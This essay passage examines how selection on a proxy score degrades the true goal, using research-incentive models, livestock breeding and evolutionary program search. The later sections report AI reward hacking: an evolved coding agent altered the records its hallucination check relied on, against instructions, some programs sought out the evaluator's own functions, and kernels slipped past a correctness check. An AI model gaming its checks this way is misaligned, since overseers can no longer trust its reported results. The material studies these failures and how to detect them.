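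A new exploit can still die out by chance while it is rare. If one headline has the exploit, and each headline with it leaves 1.1 copies on average with ordinary random variation, the exploit dies out about 82% of the time. This is little protection in a process that keeps producing new variants, because the same exploit will turn up again and has to survive this early stage only once.

### Laboratories selected on publications

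*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models a scientific community that hires and promotes on publication counts. Methods spread because productive laboratories train more of the people who found new laboratories. The simulated scientists never cheat or respond to incentives.

The model has 100 laboratories. Each has a *power*, W, which is its chance of getting a positive result when a hypothesis is true. Each also has a level of *effort*, e, between 1 and 100, which stands for everything it does to avoid false positives. Its false-positive rate, the chance of a positive result when the hypothesis is false, is W/(1 + (1 − W)e). At the start, power is 0.8 and effort is 75, so this rate is 5%. Careful work takes time, so a laboratory with effort 75 begins a study in 62.5% of time steps, while one with effort 1 begins a study in every step. One new hypothesis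 in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

After each time step, the simulation draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten more and copies the one that has earned the most credit from its publications. The new laboratory inherits its parent's methods, with a 1% chance of a small random change in each trait that can evolve in that run. Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation for a million steps, 50 times for each setting.

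When effort was fixed and power could evolve, laboratories ended up getting a positive result from every study, whether or not the hypothesis was true. Smaldino and McElreath call this case unrealistic, since no laboratory could get away with it. In the more plausible case, institutions hold power at 0.8 and effort can evolve. Effort then fell to near its minimum. The paper's equations show why, for laboratories that test only new hypotheses:

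| Per 100 time steps | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies begun | 62.5 | 100 |
| True findings published | 5 | 8 |
| False findings published | 2.8 | 60 |
| Share of findings that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless laboratory publishes nearly nine times as many papers as the careful one. It also publishes more true findings, because it runs more studies. But a reader who can't tell which findings are true gets much less from its work.

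In Smaldino and McElreath's model, replication slowed the collapse of effort but didn't stop it, even when half of all studies were replications. The conditions were very favourable to replication. Journals published every replication, at half the credit of a new finding, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it.

To find out why, they compared careful laboratories (effort 75) with careless ones (effort 15) in a simpler simulation without evolution. With enough replication, the careful laboratories did better on average, but the highest earners were careless ones that had the luck to escape a failed replication. Since the main model copies the best of ten laboratories, the few at the top matter more than the average. A heavy penalty that misses some offenders can therefore leave the winners' methods unchanged.

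Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description. Kohrt wrote the new program without help from the original authors, who joined later to discuss the results. Nearly all the results matched, but an error in the original code had stopped laboratories from using their own inherited rate of replication. In the corrected model, replication rises to almost 100% of studies after about 730,000 steps and then declines, because quick, careless replications are a good way to earn credit until effort falls so low that careless new research earns more. Effort still ends up near the minimum. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledged the error in a correction (2023) that left their conclusions unchanged.

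Smaldino and McElreath think the decline will stop only if institutions change what they reward. Stricter reviewers would limit the damage, but the pressure would remain as long as careers depended on publication counts. Smaldino and McElreath expect methods to decline if either negative results are harder to publish or careless work is faster, so publishing negative results removes only part of the problem. If every result earned the same credit, the laboratory with effort 1 would have 1.6 times the output of the careful one instead of nearly nine times, and methods would presumably decline more slowly. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* notes that some journals now accept papers before the results are known, and that these papers report negative results much more often than the rest of the literature.

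The evidence that this has happened in real science is weaker than the theoretical argument for it. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average study had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this hadn't improved despite decades of advice to use larger samples. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility* describes a separate model, by Higginson and Munafò, in which research groups benefit most from running small studies with 10% to 40% power, a range that includes the observed average. But the evolutionary model predicts a continuing decline in power, and the observed power was low but steady. Methods may have already reached a minimum by 1960, or something may have kept them from getting worse.

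### When the competitors care about the goal

Scientists' own wish to find things out could keep research methods from getting worse. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) added such a motive to a similar model. Its 100 agents could be scientists, doctors or companies. They compete on a proxy, decide how hard to work, and may also care about the goal it stands for.

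Each agent's way of working, or *practice*, is a direction, like a compass bearing. In the main example, the proxy and the goal lie 45 degrees apart. A unit of effort aimed straight at the proxy produces 1 unit of proxy and 0.71 of goal. Effort aimed straight at the goal produces 0.71 of proxy and 1 of goal, and effort aimed halfway between them produces 0.92 of each. The wider the angle, the worse the proxy. At 90 degrees, work aimed purely at the proxy does nothing for the goal, and at wider angles it harms the goal.

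The level of competition is the share of agents who count as losers. At 0.9, only the top 10% on the proxy are safe from elimination. Agents choose the effort that suits them best, given how much they dislike losing and exerting effort, and any satisfaction they get from serving the goal. In the standard runs, each loser has about a 10% chance of elimination per time step. Each eliminated agent is replaced by a newcomer who has learned a winner's practice with small errors. Newcomers don't inherit talent, so competition keeps talented agents in the system without making the next generation more talented, while any drift in practice towards the proxy accumulates.

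Braganza first ran the model for 100 steps with agents who cared only about winning. Their practices moved towards the proxy, and moved faster when competition was tougher. Some competition still helped the goal, because agents worked harder and talented ones stayed. The best level of competition was about 0.6. Above that, many agents gave up, especially those whose practices served the goal well.

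He then ran it for 10,000 steps with agents who also cared about the goal. This time, practices did not become fully oriented towards the proxy. An agent who works almost entirely for the proxy knows the work does little good, so they get less satisfaction from it and make less effort. Past a certain point, shifting practices further towards the proxy lowers performance on it, because the lost effort outweighs the gain from better aim. The resulting balance was much the same at every level of competition, which affected only how quickly the agents reached it. Braganza calls it *lock-in*, because the system stays where it is even though everyone in it values the goal and can see how poorly they are serving it. The best level of competition in the long run was only about 0.2.

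The final balance depended mainly on the quality of the proxy and on how much agents cared about the goal. Braganza therefore recommends improving the proxy where possible and strengthening people's own motivation. Reducing competition doesn't change where practices end up, but it leaves the agents happier and slows the decline, which gives people time to repair the proxy. In another version, agents could choose their practices as well as their effort. They settled almost at once on practices about twice as far from pure proxy-seeking as before. People who care about the goal do more good if their job leaves them free to pursue it.

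Braganza thinks his result fits the record of statistical power better than a decline to the worst possible methods does. It may, but several explanations could account for steady power, and nobody has measured how strong the agents' motivation would have to be in a real profession. The model's geometry also limits the damage. If the angle between the proxy and the goal is 45 degrees, an agent who pursues only the proxy still achieves 71% as much of the goal per unit of effort as one who aims straight at it.

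In this model, competitors limit the drift toward the proxy only if they can recognise the goal and work less when they aren't serving it. Scientists and doctors can do that, at least sometimes. A program that copies the most-clicked headlines is closer to Braganza's model with the motive removed, because headlines have no motives. Nothing in that version stops practices from moving all the way to the proxy.

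## What did generations of breeding for yield do to farm animals?

For decades, dairy breeders recorded how much milk each cow gave and bred from the families with the highest yields, but had no genetic measure of how easily the cows became pregnant. Livestock records cover many generations of selection on a chosen number, and researchers also measured what happened to the rest of the animal. Platforms and companies rarely provide such evidence. In the best studies, researchers also kept a *control line*, a group of animals bred without selection. If the selected animals change and a control line under the same management doesn't, better feed or housing can't explain the difference.

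### More milk and fewer pregnancies

Holsteins, the black-and-white cows that dominate American dairy farming, gave an average of 6,309 kg of milk a year in 1964 and 11,324 kg in 2004. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that the 2004 cows also took about 30 days longer to conceive.

The University of Minnesota had kept one line of Holsteins unselected since 1964 and bred another for milk, managing both the same way. The selected line followed the national trends of rising yield and falling fertility, while the control line changed in neither. Ma and colleagues conclude that the loss of fertility could only be a correlated response, since nobody was selecting for lower fertility.

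They are probably right about the main cause, but the same management may not suit both lines equally well. *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield* describes the *resource allocation theory*, which holds that an animal has limited resources, so if it puts more into milk, it has less left for fertility, movement and immune defence. Better feeding can postpone this trade-off, up to a point. A richer diet might therefore have prevented some of the loss of fertility, although the cows wouldn't have needed one without the selection.

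The cows' DNA also shows signs of selection. Ma and colleagues found 234 stretches of the genome that selection seemed to have changed, and 125 of them contained or lay close to genes known to affect fertility. So many genes affect fertility that some would turn up in any large sample of the genome, so that count is weaker evidence than it sounds. The stronger evidence is that the effects of gene variants on milk and on pregnancy were more negatively correlated in those stretches than in the genome as a whole. A calf that inherits a variant for high yield also tends to inherit the variants next to it on the chromosome, including any that reduce fertility.

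A delay of 30 days over 40 years is about 18 hours a year, too little for any farmer to see in his own herd. Fertility also has a low heritability, so farmers could always blame a bad year on something other than breeding. The official American genetic evaluations, which breeders used to choose bulls, covered only milk and fat until 1977 and did not include fertility until 2003.

### Fast growth and lame chickens

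Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, reviewed the literature on broilers (chickens raised for meat) and pigs as well as dairy cattle. They concluded that animals selected for high production seem to be more at risk of behavioural, physiological and immune problems, and attributed this to the animals' limited resources. Van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021), in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare*, reached a similar conclusion. They added that the trade-offs are often greater on intensive farms, and that past breeding goals neglected fertility, health and welfare.

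Neither paper can be used to estimate how often selection for yield does no harm, because a review that looks for undesirable effects will find them. Some side effects are desirable. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* cites a study in which hens that converted feed into eggs efficiently were less aggressive than inefficient ones, perhaps because fighting uses energy. But it also cites work linking selection for egg production to more aggressive hens. Limited resources explain why selection for yield usually worsens some other trait, but they aren't enough to predict which one.

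Breeding for yield often harmed broiler chickens' legs. Over about fifty years, broilers went from gaining 25 g a day to 100 g. For *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008), trained vets watched about 51,000 birds walk, in 176 British flocks a few days before slaughter, and scored each from 0 (normal) to 5 (unable to stand). At an average age of 40 days, one bird in thirty could hardly walk, and 27.6% scored 3 or more, a level at which studies with painkillers suggest that birds can be in pain.

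The survey had no control line, so it can't show how much of the lameness came from breeding, but it does allow a comparison between breeding and husbandry. Nearly all the birds came from two international breeding companies, and flocks made up entirely of the better breed scored 0.24 points lower on average than flocks of the other. By the survey's estimates, a farmer could get about the same improvement by slaughtering the birds five days younger or giving them three more hours of darkness a day. Getting it by reducing crowding would mean cutting 18.5 kg of chicken per square metre from an average of 31.3 kg.

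The difference between the two breeds can't show how much genes matter relative to lighting, because both breeds descend from birds that people selected hard for growth, and the comparison leaves out any harm they share. Most of the husbandry measures also probably worked by slowing growth. Chickens eat little or nothing in the dark, for example, and broken feed pellets, which were also associated with better walking, are harder to eat quickly. Plentiful feed and fast-growth genes each have less effect without the other, so lameness in this case is largely a joint product of the two. A farmer who reduces it through husbandry will usually end up with lighter birds.

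Some farms counted the birds they killed because of bad legs, but Knowles and colleagues found no relation between those counts and how well the flock walked. The poultry companies said farms kept these records inconsistently.

More recent studies complicate the link with growth. *Providing organic macro minerals and an elevated platform improved tibia characteristics* found that, at the same weight of 2.3 kg, fast-growing broilers had more crooked legs than slower-growing ones but less of another leg disorder. *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, a recent Danish study, found leg disorders in more than 10% of the broilers that died or that farmers put down, with no significant difference between types of production. It examined only dead birds, so it doesn't contradict the finding that fast-growing birds walk worse. In *Prevalence and Age-Associated Bacterial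 Chondronecrosis with Osteomyelitis Lesions in Commercial Broiler Flocks*, Asnayanti, Baskara and colleagues (2026) found that a bone infection that causes lameness in Indonesian broilers peaked late in the birds' growth. They attribute its high prevalence to stress, heat and microbes together. Selection for growth seems to have made chickens' legs more vulnerable, with local conditions affecting how many of them fail and in what way.

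### Scoring the cage instead of the hen

An animal can also score well at the expense of the animals around it. Hens in shared cages may pull out each other's feathers and sometimes kill each other, so farmers trim their beaks.

Suppose a cage holds nine hens, and one of them bullies the rest away from the feed. She lays 10 more eggs than average, but each of her eight neighbours lays 2 fewer because of her. A breeder who counts each hen's eggs will see her gain of 10, but the cage as a whole produces 6 fewer. If he fills the next generation's cages with hens like her, each hen will gain 10 eggs from her own behaviour and lose 16 to her neighbours', so the flock will lay less even though he picked the best layer. Her egg count left out the harm she did to others, just as DuPont's profits did.

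Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, tested a remedy in an experiment that began in 1982 with White Leghorns, a common egg-laying breed. He housed each cock's daughters together in a cage and selected or rejected the whole family by the cage's performance, so a hen who raised her own output by harming her sisters no longer improved her family's chances. He also kept an unselected control line in single-hen cages, where hens had no cage-mates to peck them.

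| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within the year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 living hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen originally housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total weight of eggs per hen | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

By the sixth generation, the selected hens died no more often in shared cages than the control hens did alone (9.1%). Muir suggested that farmers might no longer need to trim beaks. Most of the extra eggs came from hens staying alive. If the survivors had kept laying at the old rate of 52%, they would have laid about 181 eggs in 348 days, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the increase from 91 to 237 eggs.

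Most of the gain in survival had arrived by the third generation, which surprised Muir. Some of it may not have come from selection, because deaths from pecking also depend heavily on light, crowding and climate. The control hens lived in single cages, so their survival can't be used to tell whether some years were easier for hens in groups. But in the seventh generation, researchers put selected, control and commercial hens in the same kind of shared cage, and the selected hens kept significantly better plumage. This means the hens themselves had changed, though the fall in deaths from 68% to 8.8% may overstate how much.

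*The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) splits a hen's genetic value into a direct effect on her own performance and a social effect on each of her cage mates. In a cage of n hens, her total value is the direct effect plus (n − 1) times the social effect. If cage mates are unrelated, selecting the best individuals makes the population worse whenever V + (n − 1)C is negative, where V is the variance of the direct effects and C is their covariance with the social effects. C is negative if the genes that help a hen tend to hurt her neighbours, and the risk then grows with group size if the harm to each neighbour stays the same.

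Ellen and colleagues estimated these quantities for hens' survival and predicted how many days one generation of moderate selection would add.

| What the breeder selects on | Purebred hens, unrelated cage mates | Crossbred hens, unrelated cage mates | Crossbred hens, full sisters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hen's own survival | 9.7 | -8.1 | 8.1 |
| Average survival in the cage | 9.6 | 10.5 | 24.1 |

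In the purebred hens, where long-lived hens don't tend to harm others, selecting individuals works about as well as selecting cages, but in the crossbred hens selecting individuals shortens lives. Housing sisters together helps under either method because a bully then harms hens that share many of her genes, which lowers her own family's survival.

Experiments with Japanese quail support the theory. Muir kept quail in groups of 16 and selected them for body weight over several generations. When he chose birds only by their estimated effect on their own weight, more of them died and the quail became slightly lighter, though the weight change could have been due to chance. When he also considered their estimated effect on their companions, the quail became heavier and slightly fewer died.

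Group selection is rare in nature, or at least controversial. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists the conditions that favour it, which include small groups of close relatives that seldom exchange members, and failing groups that die out completely. A breeder can arrange all of these, but results in a commercial breeding programme were less impressive than Muir's. Ellen and colleagues describe a company that, over six generations, housed its breeding candidates singly and chose them by how long their relatives survived in family cages. Lines selected for high and low survival ended up differing by 26 to 29 days in survival time. Compared with unselected hens, the high line lived 13 days longer in the first generation, 12 days less in the fifth and 19 days longer in the sixth. The company had to mate the birds before most of the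 deaths had happened, so it had very little information to select on.

Breeders now use the method in some form. According to WATTAgNet's *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments*, companies test groups of each cock's offspring on different farms and in different types of housing, and score survival and temperament as well as eggs. A group score still covers only the traits that somebody records. A cage of peaceful hens with brittle bones would score well on eggs, and *Problems with Congestive Heart Failure and Lameness* cites osteoporosis in laying hens as a case of breeders pushing production too far. That paper is mainly about a newer problem, heart failure and bad feet in beef cattle that are now heavier at a younger age.

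### Putting fertility into the score

Dairy breeders corrected their mistake by changing what they selected for. They rank bulls by an *index*, a weighted sum of predicted traits that works like Facebook's points for likes and comments. The US Department of Agriculture's main index has included longevity since 1994 and fertility since 2003. A bull whose daughters give slightly less milk but conceive sooner can now outrank one whose daughters give more. An animal-breeding textbook on Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch education site, calls this "corrective breeding" and dates the shift to around 2000, when the problem had become apparent.

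The correction was possible because the useful variants still existed. Ma and colleagues found no variant that selection had spread to every cow, so breeders could bring back versions that had become rarer. But the correction was slow, because a bull has no pregnancies to record and breeders had to wait until his daughters had tried to conceive.

*Genomic selection* removed most of the wait by predicting a calf's value from a DNA sample, using a statistical model fitted to the DNA markers and results of earlier animals. The first official American predictions appeared in January 2009, according to *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*, and within a few years farmers were mostly using bulls that had no other evaluation. eXtension's *Genomic Selection Has Changed Dairy Sire Selection* reports that the average age at which a bull fathered the next generation of breeding bulls fell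 from about seven years to two and a half.

García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, measured the effect of genomic selection in the national database. Before genomic selection, the genetic trends in fertility, lifespan and udder health were close to zero, so the long decline had apparently already stopped. Afterwards all three improved rapidly. García-Ruiz and colleagues estimate that yearly genetic gains tripled or quadrupled for traits with low heritability and rose by 50% to 100% for yield. Milk production also kept rising steadily, according to a later study of more than 33 million cows and 154,000 bulls in five breeds, summarised by Milk SA.

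These trends describe the animals' predicted genetic merit, which is an estimate, and rapid improvement doesn't mean that cows have regained the fertility of 1964. The new index deserves as much credit as the DNA test, because genomic selection speeds up progress on whatever the index rewards. If breeders had used genomic selection in 1970, when the evaluations covered only milk and fat, fertility would probably have fallen faster.

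Genomic selection has already accelerated inbreeding, a side effect of breeding for yield. When breeders everywhere pick the same few top-ranked young bulls, the next generation's parents are more closely related. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* estimates inbreeding from the share of an animal's DNA that lies in long stretches where the copies from its two parents are identical. Among North American Holsteins, the average share rose from 12% for animals born in 2011 to 15% for those born in 2016. Breeders can limit inbreeding by restricting how many offspring each top bull leaves, but this slows progress on the index.

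## How do programs and texts exploit the automatic score they are evolved on?

Engineers use *evolutionary search*, which breeds programs on a computer, to write software, work on mathematical problems and improve AI systems. A generation can take minutes, compared with years for dairy cows, and the computer can keep a copy of every program and rerun any of them later to see how it got its score.

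### The loop

Suppose an engineer wants to fit ten equal circles into a square and make them as large as possible. She writes a simple program that chooses where the circles go. She also writes an evaluator, which runs that program, rejects any answer where circles overlap or stick out, and returns the radius as the score. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a few programs from the population, favouring high scorers.
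2. Make altered copies of them.
3. Run and score each copy.
4. Add the best copies to the population and drop the worst programs.

For decades, the changes in step 2 were mostly random, and a random change to working code usually breaks it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a large language model for this step. The model is given some of the better programs and any advice from the user, and it writes a new version. A few thousand attempts can be enough, whereas FunSearch, an earlier system with smaller language models, used millions.

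Using a language model also changes which exploits a search can reach. When changes are random, an exploit that takes five separate edits will appear only if the half-finished versions score well enough to survive. A language model can write all five edits at once, and its training data include plenty of code for running tests. Evolutionary search with a language model therefore still selects without intent, but the process that produces the edits is closer to the planning that Bartlett thought natural selection lacked.

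### Falling creatures and organisms that played dead

Older, random search provides the clearest examples of unintended exploits. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who had evolved programs, robots and simulated creatures.

Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced tall towers that never moved. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block started lowest. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times better. Each was a long pole with a heavy head, which kicked its foot off the ground and toppled over, swinging the foot high into the air. Karl Sims had seen a similar trick in 1994,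 when creatures scored on their average speed over ten simulated seconds grew tall and fell over instead of walking.

GenProg is a program that repairs faulty software by evolving it. In one trial, the goal was to fix a program that sorted numbers, and each version's score was the number of tests it passed. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

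Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, cope with high mutation rates. He didn't want them to evolve faster copying, so he tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared. Ofria switched to random inputs, like those in the main environment. Certain tasks sped up copying, and the organisms then evolved to perform them only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He solved the problem by following each line of descent in the main environment and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

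Ofria's test was meant to stop selection for speed, but it also selected for programs that looked slow when tested. Any check that decides which candidates survive can have this effect, because a candidate survives if it lacks the fault or if the check misses it.

Researchers told these anecdotes because they were interesting, and Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. A sequel, *AI Finds A Way* by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), adds 26 from other kinds of machine learning. The anecdotes show that random changes and a score are enough to produce exploits in many kinds of system. Neither collection includes a count of the runs that went as planned, so exploits could occur in one run in ten or one in ten thousand.

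### Faster code, mathematics and self-modifying agents

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write *kernels*, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on Nvidia's graphics chips. The goal was faster kernels that gave the same results as the originals, and the score was the speed of the kernels that passed a correctness check. Sakana claimed that many ran 10 to 100 times faster. Within days, outside users reported that one of the most impressive kernels was slower than the code it replaced. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company apologised and said it would revise its results.

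A kernel that skips the required computation will run fast, so a search for speed will favour it whenever it passes the correctness check.

AlphaEvolve has the same weakness, although its users could often check its answers independently. Georgiev and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known answer to most of them and improved on several. They also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited a leaky verifier (their word for the evaluator) instead of solving the problem. A verifier can leak when it checks a condition at only some of the points where it must hold. Suppose a function must never be negative and the verifier checks it at 1,000 points. The search may then settle on a function that is negative between those points.

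*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, leaves mathematicians to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" and to prove anything general that the results suggest. A verifier with loopholes therefore wastes their time more often than it leads them to publish something false. Engineers who want a faster kernel have no proof to catch such errors unless somebody writes one.

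*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolves programs that rewrite themselves. The search starts with one *coding agent*, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent analyses its test logs, proposes an improvement and edits its own code, while the language model stays the same. The new agent takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, while the original agent solved 20%.

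Much of that improvement was probably real. The same agent solved 28.9% of the problems in Polyglot, a benchmark that had played no part in its selection, while the original agent solved 14.2%. Exploiting a quirk of SWE-bench would hardly have helped on Polyglot. The benefit was smaller in the other direction, with an agent evolved on Polyglot solving 24.5% of the SWE-bench problems, compared with the original's 20%.

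In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same method to fix a fault. The language model sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it hadn't, and made up the result. A program scored each agent from 0 to 2 by searching its logs for signs of this. One agent reduced the fault and scored 1.67. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but still had the fault. It had changed the records that the check relied on, against its instructions, so the check could no longer detect the fault.

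A process that kept the highest scorer would have chosen the wrong one of these two agents. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents and report that such exploits were more frequent when they left it visible. Hiding the checking code therefore seems to make such exploits less common when a language model writes the changes, but it didn't prevent this one.

### A high score and good descendants

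The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that codes better will also be better at improving itself, since self-improvement is a coding task. In 2025, Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which is built on evidence against this. An agent's benchmark score was a poor guide to how good its descendants would be. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the problem as a mismatch between benchmark performance and the potential for self-improvement.

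Wang and colleagues therefore judge an agent by its *clade*, meaning the agent and everything descended from it. An agent might score well because of a change that makes its code harder to modify, which would hold its descendants back. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) explains that the system chooses the next agent to modify based on the performance of a parent and all its descendants. Dairy breeders similarly judged a bull by his daughters.

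The clade score removes one source of error, but the descendants take the same benchmark as their ancestor. If an agent exploits the benchmark in a way that its descendants inherit, the whole clade will score well, and the exploit will look like an ability to self-improve.

### How often does it happen?

Few studies measure how often evolved programs exploit their score. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measure this for three search methods on five tasks. They ran each method 40 times on each task, with 200 rounds per run, using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to write the changes to the programs. They checked directly whether the best program from each run had done its job, in most cases by running it again.

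| Task | What the evaluator wrongly accepted | Runs whose best program failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling 300 transactions | Schedules with only 3 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Planning data transfers | Plans that delivered nothing | 2 of 113 |
| Planning data transfers | Plans that misreported their own cost | 2 of 113 |
| Scheduling requests to a language model | Servers that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
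| Packing circles in a square | Nothing | 0 of 120 |
| Spreading points to avoid small triangles | Nothing | 0 of 120 |

The rate depended heavily on the evaluator. It ranged from about 2% to 18% when the evaluator accepted incomplete or misreported work. It was zero in 240 runs when the evaluator validated the output, though the true rate for those last two tasks could still be about 1%. The other figures are minimums, because a check finds only the kinds of failure it covers. The plans passed the check on delivery and gave the same false cost every time, so Oved and colleagues discovered the misreported costs only by comparing the plans with the real network.

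Even the 2.5% exploit rate for transactions was enough to produce a false result. One method, AdaEvolve, appeared to do 5.06 times as well as asking the language model for thousands of new programs without evolution. After Oved and colleagues removed the exploits, the ratio fell to 1.02. Researchers usually report the best of many runs, and if each run has a 2.5% chance of ending with an exploit, a batch of 40 has about a 64% chance of containing at least one. In this case, two of the three methods had an exploit among their runs.

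Copying also spread the exploit within a run. In the worst transaction run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all contained it, and more than a third of all candidates got the same inflated score. If high scorers become parents more often, an exploit that multiplies the score by five can take over quickly. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if a program with such an exploit dominates the choice of parents, the rest of the search is practically meaningless.

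The choice of language model also matters. When Oved and colleagues switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of the 118 winning transaction programs they checked contained an exploit, but three of the data-transfer programs misreported their cost. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports a more elaborate exploit on the data-transfer task with the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash. Some programs looked for the evaluator's own functions while running and tried to use them to compare possible answers. Genuine programs scored at most about 0.01, and programs with exploits typically scored above 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. That rule would also have discarded any genuine program that scored above the cutoff, and it would keep any exploit that scored below it.

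Averaging these figures into a general rate of cheating would be a mistake. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, warns against pooling different kinds of reward hacking, and a server that drops requests has little in common with a program that searches for the evaluator's functions.

Evolutionary search also made a genuine gain on one task, spreading points, where the evaluator rejected invalid answers. It beat independent attempts by 23% to 28% for the same amount of computing. On the other four tasks, its advantage was 5% or less once the exploits were gone.

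### When a language model gives the score

The evaluators in those tasks were fixed programs that measured definite quantities, such as throughput or cost. A language model can score things that are hard to measure, such as whether a text is helpful, but it has its own weaknesses, which a search can find.

Dharna and colleagues describe two cases. In the first, a system called ACES evolved programming puzzles to build an archive that covered many different combinations of skills. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills each required. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the writing model began adding comments that listed impressive skills, and the labelling model copied those lists into its labels. The archive appeared to fill with varied puzzles, but many were simple scripts with false descriptions.

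The second, Rainbow Teaming, evolved prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, so that developers could find its weak points. Another model, the evaluator, scored each prompt by the probability that the answer was unsafe. The search found prompts strange enough to confuse both models, so the evaluator rated safe answers as unsafe and the archive filled with prompts that didn't work.

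The same could happen to texts on the open web. Chatbots that answer questions from web pages cite only some of those pages, and website owners have begun rewriting theirs to get cited. In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when many writers do this repeatedly. They used six kinds of text: retail products, video games, books, general web pages, news and debate. Each kind had 20 queries, with five to ten competing documents per query.

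In each round, a fixed language model (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) ranks the documents for every query five times, in different orders. The simulation averages the results because a document's position in the list can affect its rank. A statistical program then compares the top 10% of documents with the rest on 25 measurable features, such as length, readability and the number of citations. It picks the five that best distinguish the winners and sets the winners' average on each as the target. Winning documents stay as they are, but each losing document has about a 29% chance of being rewritten towards those targets by a second model, GPT-5.4 mini, which is told to preserve the facts.

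Gao and colleagues ran this for 20 rounds, five times for each kind of text. Every five rounds, a third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the documents from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. "Alignment" in the table below is the rank correlation between a document's closeness to the winners' profile and its rated quality. A value of 1 means that documents closer to the profile always rated higher, and 0 means that closeness was unrelated to rated quality.

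| Kind of text | Alignment at start | Alignment after 20 rounds | Quality at start | Quality after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

Alignment fell in all six, by 0.068 on average. If rises and falls were equally likely, all six would fall by chance about once in 64 times. Average quality hardly changed. It rose for retail, fell most for books, and fell by less than 0.1 points for the others.

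Average alignment fell by more than half over 20 rounds, from 0.12 to 0.05, but the practical effect is small. If you took two documents at random and guessed that the one closer to the winning profile was better, you would be right about 54% of the time at the start and about 52% after 20 rounds, assuming normal distributions. In John and colleagues' terms, this is mostly an open failure with a slight closed failure, since the proxy was poor from the beginning and got slightly worse.

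The true alignment may have been somewhat stronger throughout, because the quality ratings are noisy and noise usually weakens correlations that involve them. On a sample of 60 documents, the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings.

Gao and colleagues used two controls to test whether the ranking caused the decline. In the first, the second model rewrote documents towards randomly chosen targets instead of the winners' profile. Alignment changed by +0.001 for retail, +0.014 for debate and -0.036 for news, compared with -0.047, -0.065 and -0.104 in the main experiment. This supports the view that optimizing for the ranking reduced alignment more than rewriting alone did. But the control covered only three kinds of text, and the debate run started with an alignment of 0.009, which left little room for a decline. In the second control, nobody rewrote anything, and the documents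 became neither more nor less alike. Gao and colleagues don't report alignment for that control, so it provides little evidence about the main finding.

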